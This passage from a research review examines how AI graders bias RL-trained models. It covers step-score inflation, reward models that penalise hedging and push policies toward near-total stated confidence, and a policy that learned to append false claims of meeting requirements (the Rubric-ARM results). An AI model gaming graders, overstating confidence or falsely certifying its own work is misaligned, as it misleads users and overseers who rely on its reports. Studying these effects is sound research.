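Adding up these rewards gives the logarithm of the probability that the whole solution is right. A step with h = 0.05 lowers the total by about 0.05, and one with h = 0.9 lowers it by 2.3. No step can have a positive reward, so padding a solution can't raise its total. The grader is also trained on whether each training solution reached the correct answer, which ties the total to the outcome.

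Under this grader, the policy averaged 48.5 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.7 percent with verifiable rewards and 36.9 percent with an ordinary process reward model. As its accuracy rose, the policy also used expressions such as "wait" and "let's check" more often, whereas their use hardly increased under the ordinary graders. This correlation doesn't show that the extra checking caused the better results.

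Zhang and colleagues then tested parts of the method separately. When they took the logarithm of an ordinary grader's scores, answers quickly became shorter, as expected if every step lowers the total. But answers also became shorter when they kept their own grader and rewarded 1 − h without the logarithm. Since 1 − h is never negative, summing these scores should have favoured more steps. A policy's behaviour therefore depends not only on the arithmetic of the combining rule, but also on how the scores vary among its rollouts and on the baseline that the training program subtracts.

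Another remedy is to mix in some verifiable rewards, though its success may depend on the grader. Cheng and colleagues trained their larger mathematics model with checked answers for 10 percent of the problems and step scores for all of them. Training remained stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3 percent. Nearly all of the improvement over step scores alone came from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5 percent instead of 60. When Gadetsky and colleagues tried the same mixture with their human-labelled grader, all three policies still hacked the reward, and the smallest did so earlier than without the checked answers.

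*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only on problems where every rollout gets the wrong answer. A verifiable reward alone would produce no update on these problems. When some rollouts succeed and others fail, the verifiable reward alone determines the update. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
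| Final answer only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product, only when every rollout fails | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Sum of later step scores | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| Sum, only when every rollout fails (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The restriction made more difference than the combining rule. It removed almost all of the damage done by the product, and with it, the product and the sum gave similar results. The damage also depends on the policy. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.0 percent on MATH-500 when trained on the unrestricted product, compared with 61.7 percent when trained on final answers alone.

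Agrawal and colleagues used a second process reward model to check whether higher step scores meant better reasoning. On hard problems, the policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 with its own grader but 0.03 with the second. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 with the first grader and 0.14 with the second. Both policies got fewer than 2 percent of the answers right, so much of the product-trained policy's high score seems to reflect one grader's biases.

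VeriGate still adds up the scores of later steps and compares the totals within each group, so a constant added to every total cancels out. This doesn't fully protect against step inflation, because if a grader gives every step an extra 0.1, a token with ten steps still to come gains more than a token with two, so the bonus doesn't cancel out. The restriction limits how often this can matter, but it also requires problems whose answers a program can check.

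## Do AI graders teach models to sound certain and vouch for their own work?

A written solution often contains remarks about the solution itself, such as "I'm not entirely sure" or "this meets every requirement". A grader can have good reason to consider these remarks, because doubt often accompanies mistakes. Doing so becomes a bias when the grader treats a remark the same way whether or not it is true.

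### Doubt costs more than boasting earns

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) identified reward models as a likely source of overconfidence in the chat models trained with them. They had an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project score answers to questions about capital cities, varying the phrase that introduced each answer. Plain statements ("It's ...") scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by phrases of certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's ...") at 0.82 and phrases of doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's ...") at −1.86.

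The human preferences used to train the reward model lean slightly the same way. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the preferred ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95 percent compared with 2.72 percent.

Released models are consistent with this. Before preference training, versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, and the versions trained on preferences did the reverse. But the later versions had also received other training, so this comparison can't isolate the reward model's effect.

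In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one ending with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was bad. This is compatible with the low marks for "I'm 100% certain", because the study compared high confidence with low confidence, not with answers that stated no confidence level.

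### A hedged right answer against a plain wrong one

Two years later, Fein and colleagues repeated the test on five reward models, four of them much newer. Every answer had one of two forms: "The answer is ..." or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". A reward model that is able to solve the problem should rank the four possible answers in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong.

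A hedge should therefore slightly lower the grade of a correct answer and raise that of a wrong one, but never put a correct answer below a wrong one. The first two columns of figures below come from a multiple-choice version of the school math dataset GSM8K. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy across four question sets when the correct answer is hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) |
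|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 32.0% | 26.7% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% | 1.8% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% | 3.3% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 5.6% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 0.7% | 27.1 |

The last row compares hedged correct answers with unhedged wrong ones. If the correct result of a problem is 18, for example, one answer reads "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 18" and the other reads "The answer is 20". Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer higher in only 26.5 percent of such cases, so a policy would usually have received a higher reward for the unhedged wrong answer. The model led the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models when Fein and colleagues tested it.

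A reward model might reasonably score a correct answer lower for hedging when it can identify the answer as correct, since the doubt is then misplaced. But on these problems, Skywork-Llama-8B also penalized hedging when it failed to rank the correct answer above the wrong one. In those cases, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version every time.

The first row describes the reward model that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested in 2024. Hedging reduced its accuracy the least, but its accuracy had less room to fall, because it had performed at chance on school mathematics in the length test. The newer models are far better at recognizing correct answers, and they penalize doubt more consistently. But Fein and colleagues removed most of this penalty by editing the reward models' internal activations, so judging correctness doesn't require it.

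How graders treat hedging also depends on the subject. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with tempting wrong answers, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a hedged wrong answer to a plain one 62.6 percent of the time, which is the sensible direction.

Full-length answers give a milder result. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had ranked and had a language model make the worse answer sound more assertive and the better one less so. They kept the 351 pairs for which a stronger model confirmed that the ranking still held. The rewriting turned 5.9 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong, compared with 11.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 23.3 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 68.4 percent for Prometheus, a model fine-tuned to act as a judge.

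For the reward model in the last row of the table, the share was only 6.3 percent, probably in part because the answers were longer. A hedge makes up half of a one-line answer, whereas a full answer gives the grader plenty of other evidence about quality. An assertive tone is also a weaker signal than an open admission of doubt. And some of the 6.3 percent may be noise. Across all nine kinds of edit that Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested on this reward model, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right. For Prometheus, across twelve kinds of edit, the figures were 1,251 and 352, a difference that noise can't explain.

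### From the reward model to the policy

Leng and colleagues also trained policies, and one of their comparisons comes close to isolating the reward model's bias. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. Two copies of the policy trained on the same prompts, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 at the end of the answer. One of these copies trained under an ordinary reward model, and the other under a corrected version that the researchers had fine-tuned to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. A third copy trained under the ordinary reward model on prompts that never asked for confidence.

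They measured the result using expected calibration error. They grouped the policy's answers by stated confidence, found the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that always states 90 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time has an error of 30 points. The table shows the Llama model's error when it answered at once, without written working.

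| Test | Before training | Ordinary reward model, confidence never requested | Ordinary reward model, confidence requested | Corrected reward model, confidence requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
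| Professional subjects | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The policies in the last two columns differ only in the reward model. The one trained with the corrected reward model had a lower error on all six tests, and the same was true for Mistral. When the Llama model wrote out its working on GSM8K, the correction lowered the error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7.

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error is its average stated confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy back gives the average confidence. On CommonsenseQA, this calculation puts the Llama model's average confidence at about 93 percent before training, nearly 100 percent after training with the ordinary reward model, and 89 percent after training with the corrected one. With the ordinary reward model, average confidence was at least 98.8 percent on every test, and on GSM8K the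 model seems to have claimed full confidence almost every time while getting about 10 percent of its answers right.

If a model always states full confidence, readers can't use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues also measured how well confidence separates the two, using the probability that a correct answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores carry no information about which answers are right. On CommonsenseQA, the value was 0.59 before training, 0.51 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 0.56 after training with the corrected one. On five of the six tests, the Llama model's confidence was a better guide to which answers were right under the corrected reward model than under the ordinary one.

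This is good evidence that the way a reward model scores confidence affects how the policy expresses it. But the corrected reward model's extra training rewarded a sensible use of confidence as well as removing the bias, so the experiment compares a bad incentive with a deliberately good one. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on confidence might have produced a result in between.

The policy trained with ordinary PPO, which never had to state its confidence during training, is the counterexample. Leng and colleagues write that this training worsened calibration, but for the Llama model in the table, calibration error fell on four of the six tests. By the same arithmetic, the model's average confidence rose on all six, but by less than 2 points each time, and accuracy usually rose by more. A reward model can hardly reinforce high confidence scores in training answers that contain none,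 so any effect on this policy's confidence must have been indirect.

The result may be weak evidence about reasoning in ordinary prose, where nobody asks for a number. There, the policy chooses whether to write "probably" or "it follows that", and the penalty on hedging should make "probably" less common only if the policy already writes it in some rollouts and not in others. Chat models rarely hedge by default. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave nine of them multiple-choice questions without asking about certainty, only 5 percent of the answers contained any phrase of doubt or certainty. If a policy rarely hedges, the bias may prevent it from learning to hedge more than it removes existing hedges.

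### Displays of second thoughts

A model can look reliable by expressing confidence or by appearing to reconsider. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) noticed that judges from the DeepSeek family tended to prefer the second of two answers. They suspected that the judges treated the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion, because reasoning models are usually trained on examples that work through a problem at length before giving the final answer.

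To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The judges then chose the second answer more often, though neither answer had changed. The researchers named this superficial reflection bias.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues measured the phrase's effect on eleven judges using 500 pairs, always with the better answer first. The share of correct verdicts that the phrase turned wrong was lowest for Qwen3-8B, at 7.1 percent (about 31 of 435), and highest for the older Qwen2.5-7B, at 33.7 percent (about 149 of 441). It was 11.4 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.5 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, so judges trained to reason at length were not unusually susceptible, contrary to what the original explanation might suggest.

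Some of this may have little to do with reflection, because judges also react to irrelevant text. In another experiment, Wang, Lou and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" into the better answer. This lowered the average accuracy of five judges from 75 to 57 percent on one dataset, and by 6 to 9 points on three others. A fairer test of superficial reflection would compare the "wait" phrase with a neutral phrase in the same place.

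The larger obstacle is that the experimenters wrote the phrase and put it outside both answers, where a policy cannot write. At most, a policy could open its own answer with "Wait, let me think about it". That might help if the judge compares answers in pairs and sees this one second, because the phrase could make the earlier answer look like a draft. A judge that scores one answer at a time sees no earlier answer, so the phrase could not have that effect. The measurements therefore show how the judges respond to the phrase, but not whether training would reinforce such phrases.

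An increase in how often a model writes "wait" after training also doesn't show that its grader has this bias. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, such expressions became ten times as common when a program checked only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues used a grader that estimated where the reasoning goes wrong, and both these expressions and accuracy increased.

### A policy that certifies its own answers

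The clearest case of a learned display is in Liu and Wang's *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO under four rubric-based graders. Two of them, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM, compare answers in pairs and judge by reading alone. The other two are versions of Liu and Wang's own grader, ReVeR, which scores each answer separately and can run a short program to check requirements such as a word limit.

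They then tested the policies on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can verify. The strict score applies the requirements to the whole answer. The loose score also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes its first line, last line, or bold and italic markers.

| Grader used in training | Answers ending in a summary or self-assessment | Of these, explicit claims of compliance | Strict score | Loose score |
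|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10 | 1 | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| ReVeR, first version | 15 | 2 | 76.0% | 79.7% |
| ReVeR, second version | 23 | 2 | 76.0% | 79.1% |

After training under Rubric-ARM, the policy ended 133 of its 541 answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work, up from 10 before training. In 56 of those answers it stated outright that it had met the requirements, up from 1. But the share of prompts on which it met every requirement fell by almost 9 percentage points.

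The policy's loose score was slightly higher than before training, so the answers themselves were no worse. The failures came from the text it added around them. For example, if a prompt asks for a reply entirely in capitals, a closing note in ordinary letters that confirms the capitals breaks the rule. On a second test with 1,200 prompts, the policy failed 63 percent of the requirements about capital letters, up from 4 percent, and 228 answers contained a statement of compliance, up from 14.

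One of Liu and Wang's examples suggests how a claim like this could raise an answer's score. A prompt asked for at least 15 uses of the letter p, and one answer had 16 while the other had 13. ReVeR counted them with a program and chose the answer with 16 in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had the same requirement in its rubric but chose the answer with 13 every time, in three repeats with both orders. One of its verdicts included the claim that only the answer with 13 met the requirement. A confident statement that the requirement has been met doesn't change a program's count, but a judge that can't count reliably has to rely on other evidence, and such a statement is the easiest for a policy to supply.

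That can't be the whole explanation, because Rubric-RM also judges by reading alone, and its policy hardly ever certified itself. Rubric-RM was also the less accurate of the two at picking the better answer, averaging 63.9 percent on a collection of tests against 66.3 percent for Rubric-ARM. The graders also differ in their rubrics and training, and Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so chance may have played a part. Comparing Rubric-ARM's judgments of finished answers with and without an added claim of compliance would settle whether the grader itself favours self-certification.

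How the policy trains on the verdicts also matters. Liu and Wang used the same grader for direct preference optimization, in which the grader picks the best and worst of eight answers once and the policy then learns from those fixed pairs. The policy's strict score rose to 73.9 percent when it was trained this way under Rubric-ARM. In GRPO, the grader judges the policy's latest answers throughout the run, so a habit that wins slightly more often can become more common and keep winning. The drift penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it did little to stop a rare habit from spreading. In this run, the odds of a closing summary or self-assessment rose about 17-fold.

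Testing with another AI grader might not have revealed the problem. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as the judge, the policy's score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, the highest of all the policies. Correcting for style reduced the gain to 2.5 points. Arena-Hard also failed to show the harm done by a planted bonus for self-praise in the CHERRL experiments. Liu and Wang's policy learned a closely related habit without a planted reward.

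### When such remarks are useful

Stated confidence is useful when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured the benefit in a game with 25 players per version. In each of 50 rounds, an AI system named the capital of an obscure country and expressed certainty or doubt, and the player chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Relying on a right answer gained a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. If the answer is right with probability p, relying on it scores 2p − 1 points on average, which is better than looking it up only when p is above one half.

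When the phrases always matched the truth, players made the right choice 97 percent of the time. In another version, the system was confidently wrong in five of the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly in 76 percent of those rounds and in only 86 percent of the later ones, even though the phrases were accurate by then. When the system instead expressed needless doubt five times, players did worse at first, choosing correctly 66 percent of the time, but they recovered to 98 percent.

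Real models' phrases of certainty and doubt are much less reliable than the ideal version, but they still carry some information. In the multiple-choice test with nine chat models, answers with a phrase of certainty were right 53 percent of the time and answers with a phrase of doubt 32 percent. Under the game's scoring, relying on the certain answers would earn 0.06 points per question, and relying on the doubtful ones would lose 0.36. A grader that trains away the doubt removes the warning that would save the reader those points. This can happen even if the policy never adds phrases of certainty. In a separate test without feedback, people relied on plain statements nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty, so an answer without a hedge already reads as a confident one.

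To reward confidence only where it is deserved, a grader needs some independent estimate of whether the answer is good. Leng and colleagues built one version of this. Their program removes the confidence score before the reward model reads the answer, and then adds

2 × (reward − recent average reward) × (confidence − 0.5),

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above the recent average gains another point if the policy stated full confidence and loses one if it stated none. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed. On CommonsenseQA, this brought the Llama model's calibration error down to 4.6 points when it answered directly, compared with 22.2 under the ordinary reward. The method is only as good as the reward model's view of the answer, however. If the reward model overrates a fluent mistake, the formula pays the policy extra for being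 sure of it.

Self-checking is useful if it can still change the answer or if it gives the reader something to verify. Substituting a result back into the equation does both. In Wang and Reid's comparison, extra checking was associated with correct answers, but restatement was not. A closing line such as "this response meets all the requirements" comes too late to correct anything and offers no evidence. Readers can at least check a claim such as "the letter p appears 16 times", and a grader that uses a program can withhold credit if the count is wrong.

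## Do AI graders mark down unusual but correct reasoning?

Proofs are good material for testing whether AI graders favour conventional reasoning, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how conventional it is. Experts can confirm that an unusual proof is correct and compare the mark it got with the mark it deserved. Paired edits don't allow this comparison.

### A marking scheme built from one proof

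Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs that three AI models had written for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem to keep the marks consistent. A Gemini model wrote these schemes from the official solutions, listing the steps that earn points, the observations that earn nothing and the deductions for typical mistakes.

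AI-written marking schemes make it hard to credit partial progress along a different route. Experts who reviewed a sample of these schemes found that they usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the contest's own scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student had justified. The AI-written schemes gave it for steps in the official proof, so a student who reached a useful bound another way might not receive that credit.

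A complete solution can score badly if it uses a different method from the one in the grading scheme. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used schemes of this kind to train a small model to write proofs, and published a few of them. One problem asks for the number of ways to draw two paths on a grid, moving only up or right, so that they never meet. The scheme gives one point for counting all 4,900 pairs of paths and five for using a standard trick, swapping the ends of two paths where they first meet, to show that 3,150 pairs do meet. The last point is for the answer, 1,750. A solver could instead go through the grid row by row, keeping a tally of the pairs that are still apart. This also gives 1,750, but on a literal reading of the scheme it earns one point out of seven.

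A scheme can avoid this by listing more than one route. Another published scheme, for a geometry problem, lists one route that uses a classical theorem and one that works directly with angles, each worth seven points. But the model that writes the scheme has to generate the alternatives in advance, and the experts doubted it could do so without examples.

The grader's instructions are another safeguard. In their main prompt, Ma and colleagues call the scheme "advisory guidance, not a script" and treat the official solution as sufficient but not the only acceptable one. If a proof takes another valid route, the grader should match each step to the scheme item that does the same logical job and award that item's points. The proof could then earn full marks under the row-by-row tally.

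### Flexible and strict instructions

Ma and colleagues compared this flexible prompt with a strict one that penalizes departures from the scheme. In the table, error is the average distance from the experts' mark, and bias is positive if the grader was too generous and negative if it was too harsh. Rank agreement measures how closely the grader's ordering of the three proofs for each problem matched the experts', with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

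| Grader | Error, flexible | Error, strict | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict | Rank agreement, flexible | Rank agreement, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The strict prompt lowered marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points under all three graders. That helped Gemini and o4-mini, whose marks had been too high, and hurt o3, whose marks had been right on average. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strong model can apply a scheme flexibly, while a weaker one needs to follow it strictly.

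For training, though, the last two columns matter more, because uniform generosity has no effect under GRPO. All three graders had higher rank agreement when given the flexible prompt. The differences are small, and they cover all the proofs together, so we can't tell whether the strict prompt misranked unusual proofs in particular.

Qu and colleagues made the opposite choice for their grader, gpt-oss-20b. They tested it on 438 proofs that humans had marked, measuring each mark relative to the average for its problem, which removes any constant generosity. The error was 1.21 with a strict prompt and 1.43 with the flexible one, so they trained with the strict prompt. This fits the view that weaker graders need firmer instructions, since gpt-oss-20b is a fairly small model.

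The paper describes that strict prompt as rejecting solutions that deviate from the rubric, but the printed version requires the grader to give a different valid method the points for equivalent steps. It also requires an automatic penalty for omitting a rubric step. The row-by-row tally omits the swapping trick, so a grader marking it would have to break one of these instructions.

### Abandoned attempts and impressive frameworks

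ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues built, runs o3 five times with the flexible prompt, the official solution and the marking scheme, then combines the results. It scored 10.8 percent of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2 percent more than one point too low. The researchers then read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' mark by two points or more.

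Some valid proofs lost marks because of failed attempts earlier in the same response. On a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific olympiad, DeepSeek-R1 wrote down incorrect equations and drew a false conclusion, then started again and found a valid solution. The experts marked the final argument, but ProofGrader added up the mistakes from every attempt, which can leave a correct proof with almost no marks.

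Penalizing false starts could discourage exploration, since an unfamiliar approach probably takes more of them than a familiar one. The effect depends on whether the grader sees them. If the policy has a reasoning trace that the grader doesn't read, it can fail there and present a clean proof. If it writes its solution directly, every abandoned attempt may lower its score, and the safest choice is a method that usually works the first time.

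ProofGrader also penalised small slips too heavily. One proof used coordinates to solve a geometry problem, which was a valid approach, but mislabelled a point. The grader treated everything that depended on that point as unproved, although human markers would have given the proof high partial credit. The proof lost marks because of the mislabelled point, not because it used coordinates. None of the failures that Ma and colleagues describe is a clear case of a grader rejecting a flawless proof because its method was unusual.

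An elaborate method sometimes even helped a proof's grade. Gemini attempted another olympiad problem with its own "height function" and never checked the conditions its argument needed. ProofGrader tended to reward such frameworks for their structure and technical vocabulary. It also overrated proofs that followed the marking scheme's layout of sections and lemmas but had a false central claim. If a policy learns anything from these errors, it may learn to use a conventional layout more than conventional ideas.

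### Why not remove the official solution?

The obvious way to free a grader from the official route is to give it only the problem and the proof. Ma and colleagues tried this with o3, and it made the marks much worse:

| Material given to o3 | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the problem and the proof | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Official solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
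| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Without the extra material, o3 inflated the scores of bad proofs most, giving those that experts had scored 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. For proofs that experts had scored 5 to 7, its marks were 0.8 points lower without the material than with it. Grading without the material therefore narrows the score gap between bad and good proofs, and the policy learns from that gap.

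Polished presentation accounts for part of this. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two versions of o3 disagreed most, all by at least four points. In 80 percent of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental error. For example, one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem relied on an inequality that doesn't always hold. o3 alone gave it 7 points, while o3 with the official solution and the scheme gave it 1. Because these 20 proofs were chosen for their large disagreements, we can't tell from them how much of the 1.7 points comes from polish. A grader that can't solve the problem may also have trouble judging how much progress a proof makes.

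The extra material makes the mark depend on how the scheme was written. When Ma and colleagues had the same Gemini model write a new scheme from the same prompt, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. With a scheme written by o3, it was 1.20. Some of this increase comes from the comparison itself, because the experts had the original scheme when they marked the proofs. They were told to credit other valid routes, but if they still undervalued one, a grader that made the same mistake using the same scheme would look accurate.

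A grader without a reference solution rewards proofs that merely look good, while a grader with one may reward proofs for resembling it. Nobody has measured how large the second effect is. In training, Qu and colleagues dropped the official solution and kept only the marking scheme, which made the marks slightly more accurate in their test. This doesn't resolve the dilemma, because a scheme that rewards the steps of a particular solution still favors proofs that follow it.

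Even with the extra material, AI graders agree with experts less than experts agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed proofs by planting errors in official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with large differences in marks counting more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. In the main comparison of 14 models, none reached 0.70 with the experts, even with the official solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

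The extra material helped some graders, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed more closely with the experts without it, because smaller models often failed to follow the official solution and made things up. Every proof in this test began as an official solution, so the results only cover familiar approaches. A grader that relies on the reference could well do worse on an unusual proof.

### When the rubric bans a method

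In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a preference for conventional methods, because one of their rubrics includes that preference. They gathered more than 1,300 AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems. Human markers were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if its approach differed from the reference. Seven AI judges then marked the proofs twice, once with each of two rubrics. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems, whereas under the course rubric the judges must penalize advanced theorems that a proof uses without deriving them.

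The ban lowered marks slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average mark for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell from 0.957 to 0.926, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.883 to 0.866. The judge DeepSeek-V3 changed more than these averages suggest. Under the expert rubric, it failed 12.3 percent of the proofs that the human markers had passed, and under the course rubric it failed 16.1 percent. Many of the additional failures may follow from the rubric's instructions. A written preference for ordinary methods can therefore lower a judge's marks for correct proofs, though the effect on these judges was weak.

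When the rubric didn't require proofs to follow convention, the judges passed wrong proofs more often than they failed correct ones. DeepSeek-V3 was the harshest of the seven judges under the expert rubric, but it still passed 39.6 percent of the proofs that the human markers had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0 percent of them, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 percent. At the human markers' overall pass rate of 67.7 percent, DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly fail about 83 of every 1,000 proofs and wrongly pass about 128.

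This is evidence against a strong general tendency to reject unfamiliar reasoning, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one. If only one correct proof in twenty took an unusual route, a judge could fail half of the unusual ones and add just 2.5 percentage points to its failure rate on correct proofs. The human marks might also hide the problem. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their markers may have undercounted valid non-standard proofs, and when a marker and a judge both fail such a proof, it counts as agreement.

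The judges' errors also varied by subject. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked proofs 0.14 and 0.15 below the human level. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to judges demanding steps that specialists take for granted. On algorithms, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 scored 0.05 and 0.07 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that these judges likely penalized correct pseudocode that departed from familiar templates. That would be a case of marking down unusual but correct work, but they did not test this explanation. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high.

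Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether graders prefer proofs that look mathematical. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Each correlation explains less than 3 percent of the variation in marks, and better proofs may contain more notation.

### What under-marking would do in training

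Under GRPO, whether a low mark discourages an unusual proof depends on the marks of the other rollouts in its group. For example, a correct proof might get 3 points out of 7 because it skips steps in the grading scheme. If the other seven rollouts are failures with 1 point each, the proof's advantage is about +2.6, and training strongly reinforces it. If four of the others are conventional proofs with 7 points and three are failures with 1 point, its advantage is about −0.4, and training makes it less likely.

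If under-marking suppresses unusual reasoning, it should do so mainly on problems that the policy can already solve conventionally. Where the conventional approach fails, an unusual solution can still get the highest mark in the group even if it is under-marked.

Qu and colleagues trained a model using marks of this kind. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate proofs by a much larger DeepSeek model. They then used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no drift penalty, with gpt-oss-20b marking each proof against its scheme. During the GRPO stage, the model's score rose from 33.3 to 44.9 percent on the problems from Ma and colleagues, but only from 39.5 to 40.0 percent on a second set of olympiad proofs.

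An experienced human evaluator found the trained model's proofs well structured, explicit and easy to follow, and found that the model strongly preferred heavy computation in geometry. Qu and colleagues write that the model, like most language models, tends to calculate instead of looking early for an elegant structural idea. They think this "likely reflects the style of reasoning that current RL procedures optimize for".

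That is a reasonable guess, but the run can't confirm it, because Qu and colleagues didn't count the methods the model used before and after reinforcement learning or train a second copy under a different grader. The habit could have come from the original Qwen model or from the DeepSeek proofs. It also fits poorly with the idea that marking schemes push a policy towards the official solution. The published geometry scheme rewards a classical theorem or a direct argument about angles, so a policy that followed it closely would do less heavy computation.

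A simpler reason why computation is rewarded may be that long calculations are hard to check. The evaluator found no clear sign of reward hacking and agreed with the AI grader used for testing, Gemini 3 Pro, on most problems. Their one large disagreement was over a computation-heavy solution to a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote it using a program that has the model revise its proofs over many rounds. The evaluator rejected it for an algebraic error and too many gaps. One solution is very little evidence, and other models often tried similar approaches to the same problem.

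The claim that AI graders train unusual derivations out of a model is therefore an inference from the graders' known errors and the way GRPO uses their marks. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a policy on the same problems with the same grader, which would use marking schemes with a single route for one copy and several routes for the other. Experts would then count the different valid methods in each copy's proofs.

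## Does a grader pull the model towards its own way of writing?

A language model used as a grader may give higher scores to answers written the way it writes. Researchers call a grader's tendency to favour its own answers self-preference. During training, the grader usually scores the policy's answers, not its own, so self-preference matters only if it extends to text that resembles the grader's. If it does, the policy could raise its score by writing more like the grader.

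### Separating bias from quality

A judge that prefers its own answer may simply be right. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, call self-preference legitimate when outside judges agree with the choice and illegitimate when they don't. Suppose model A compares 100 of its own answers with 100 by model B, and a panel of three unrelated models judges the same pairs. These numbers are invented:

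| | Panel prefers A's answer | Panel prefers B's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prefers its own answer | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| A prefers B's answer | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

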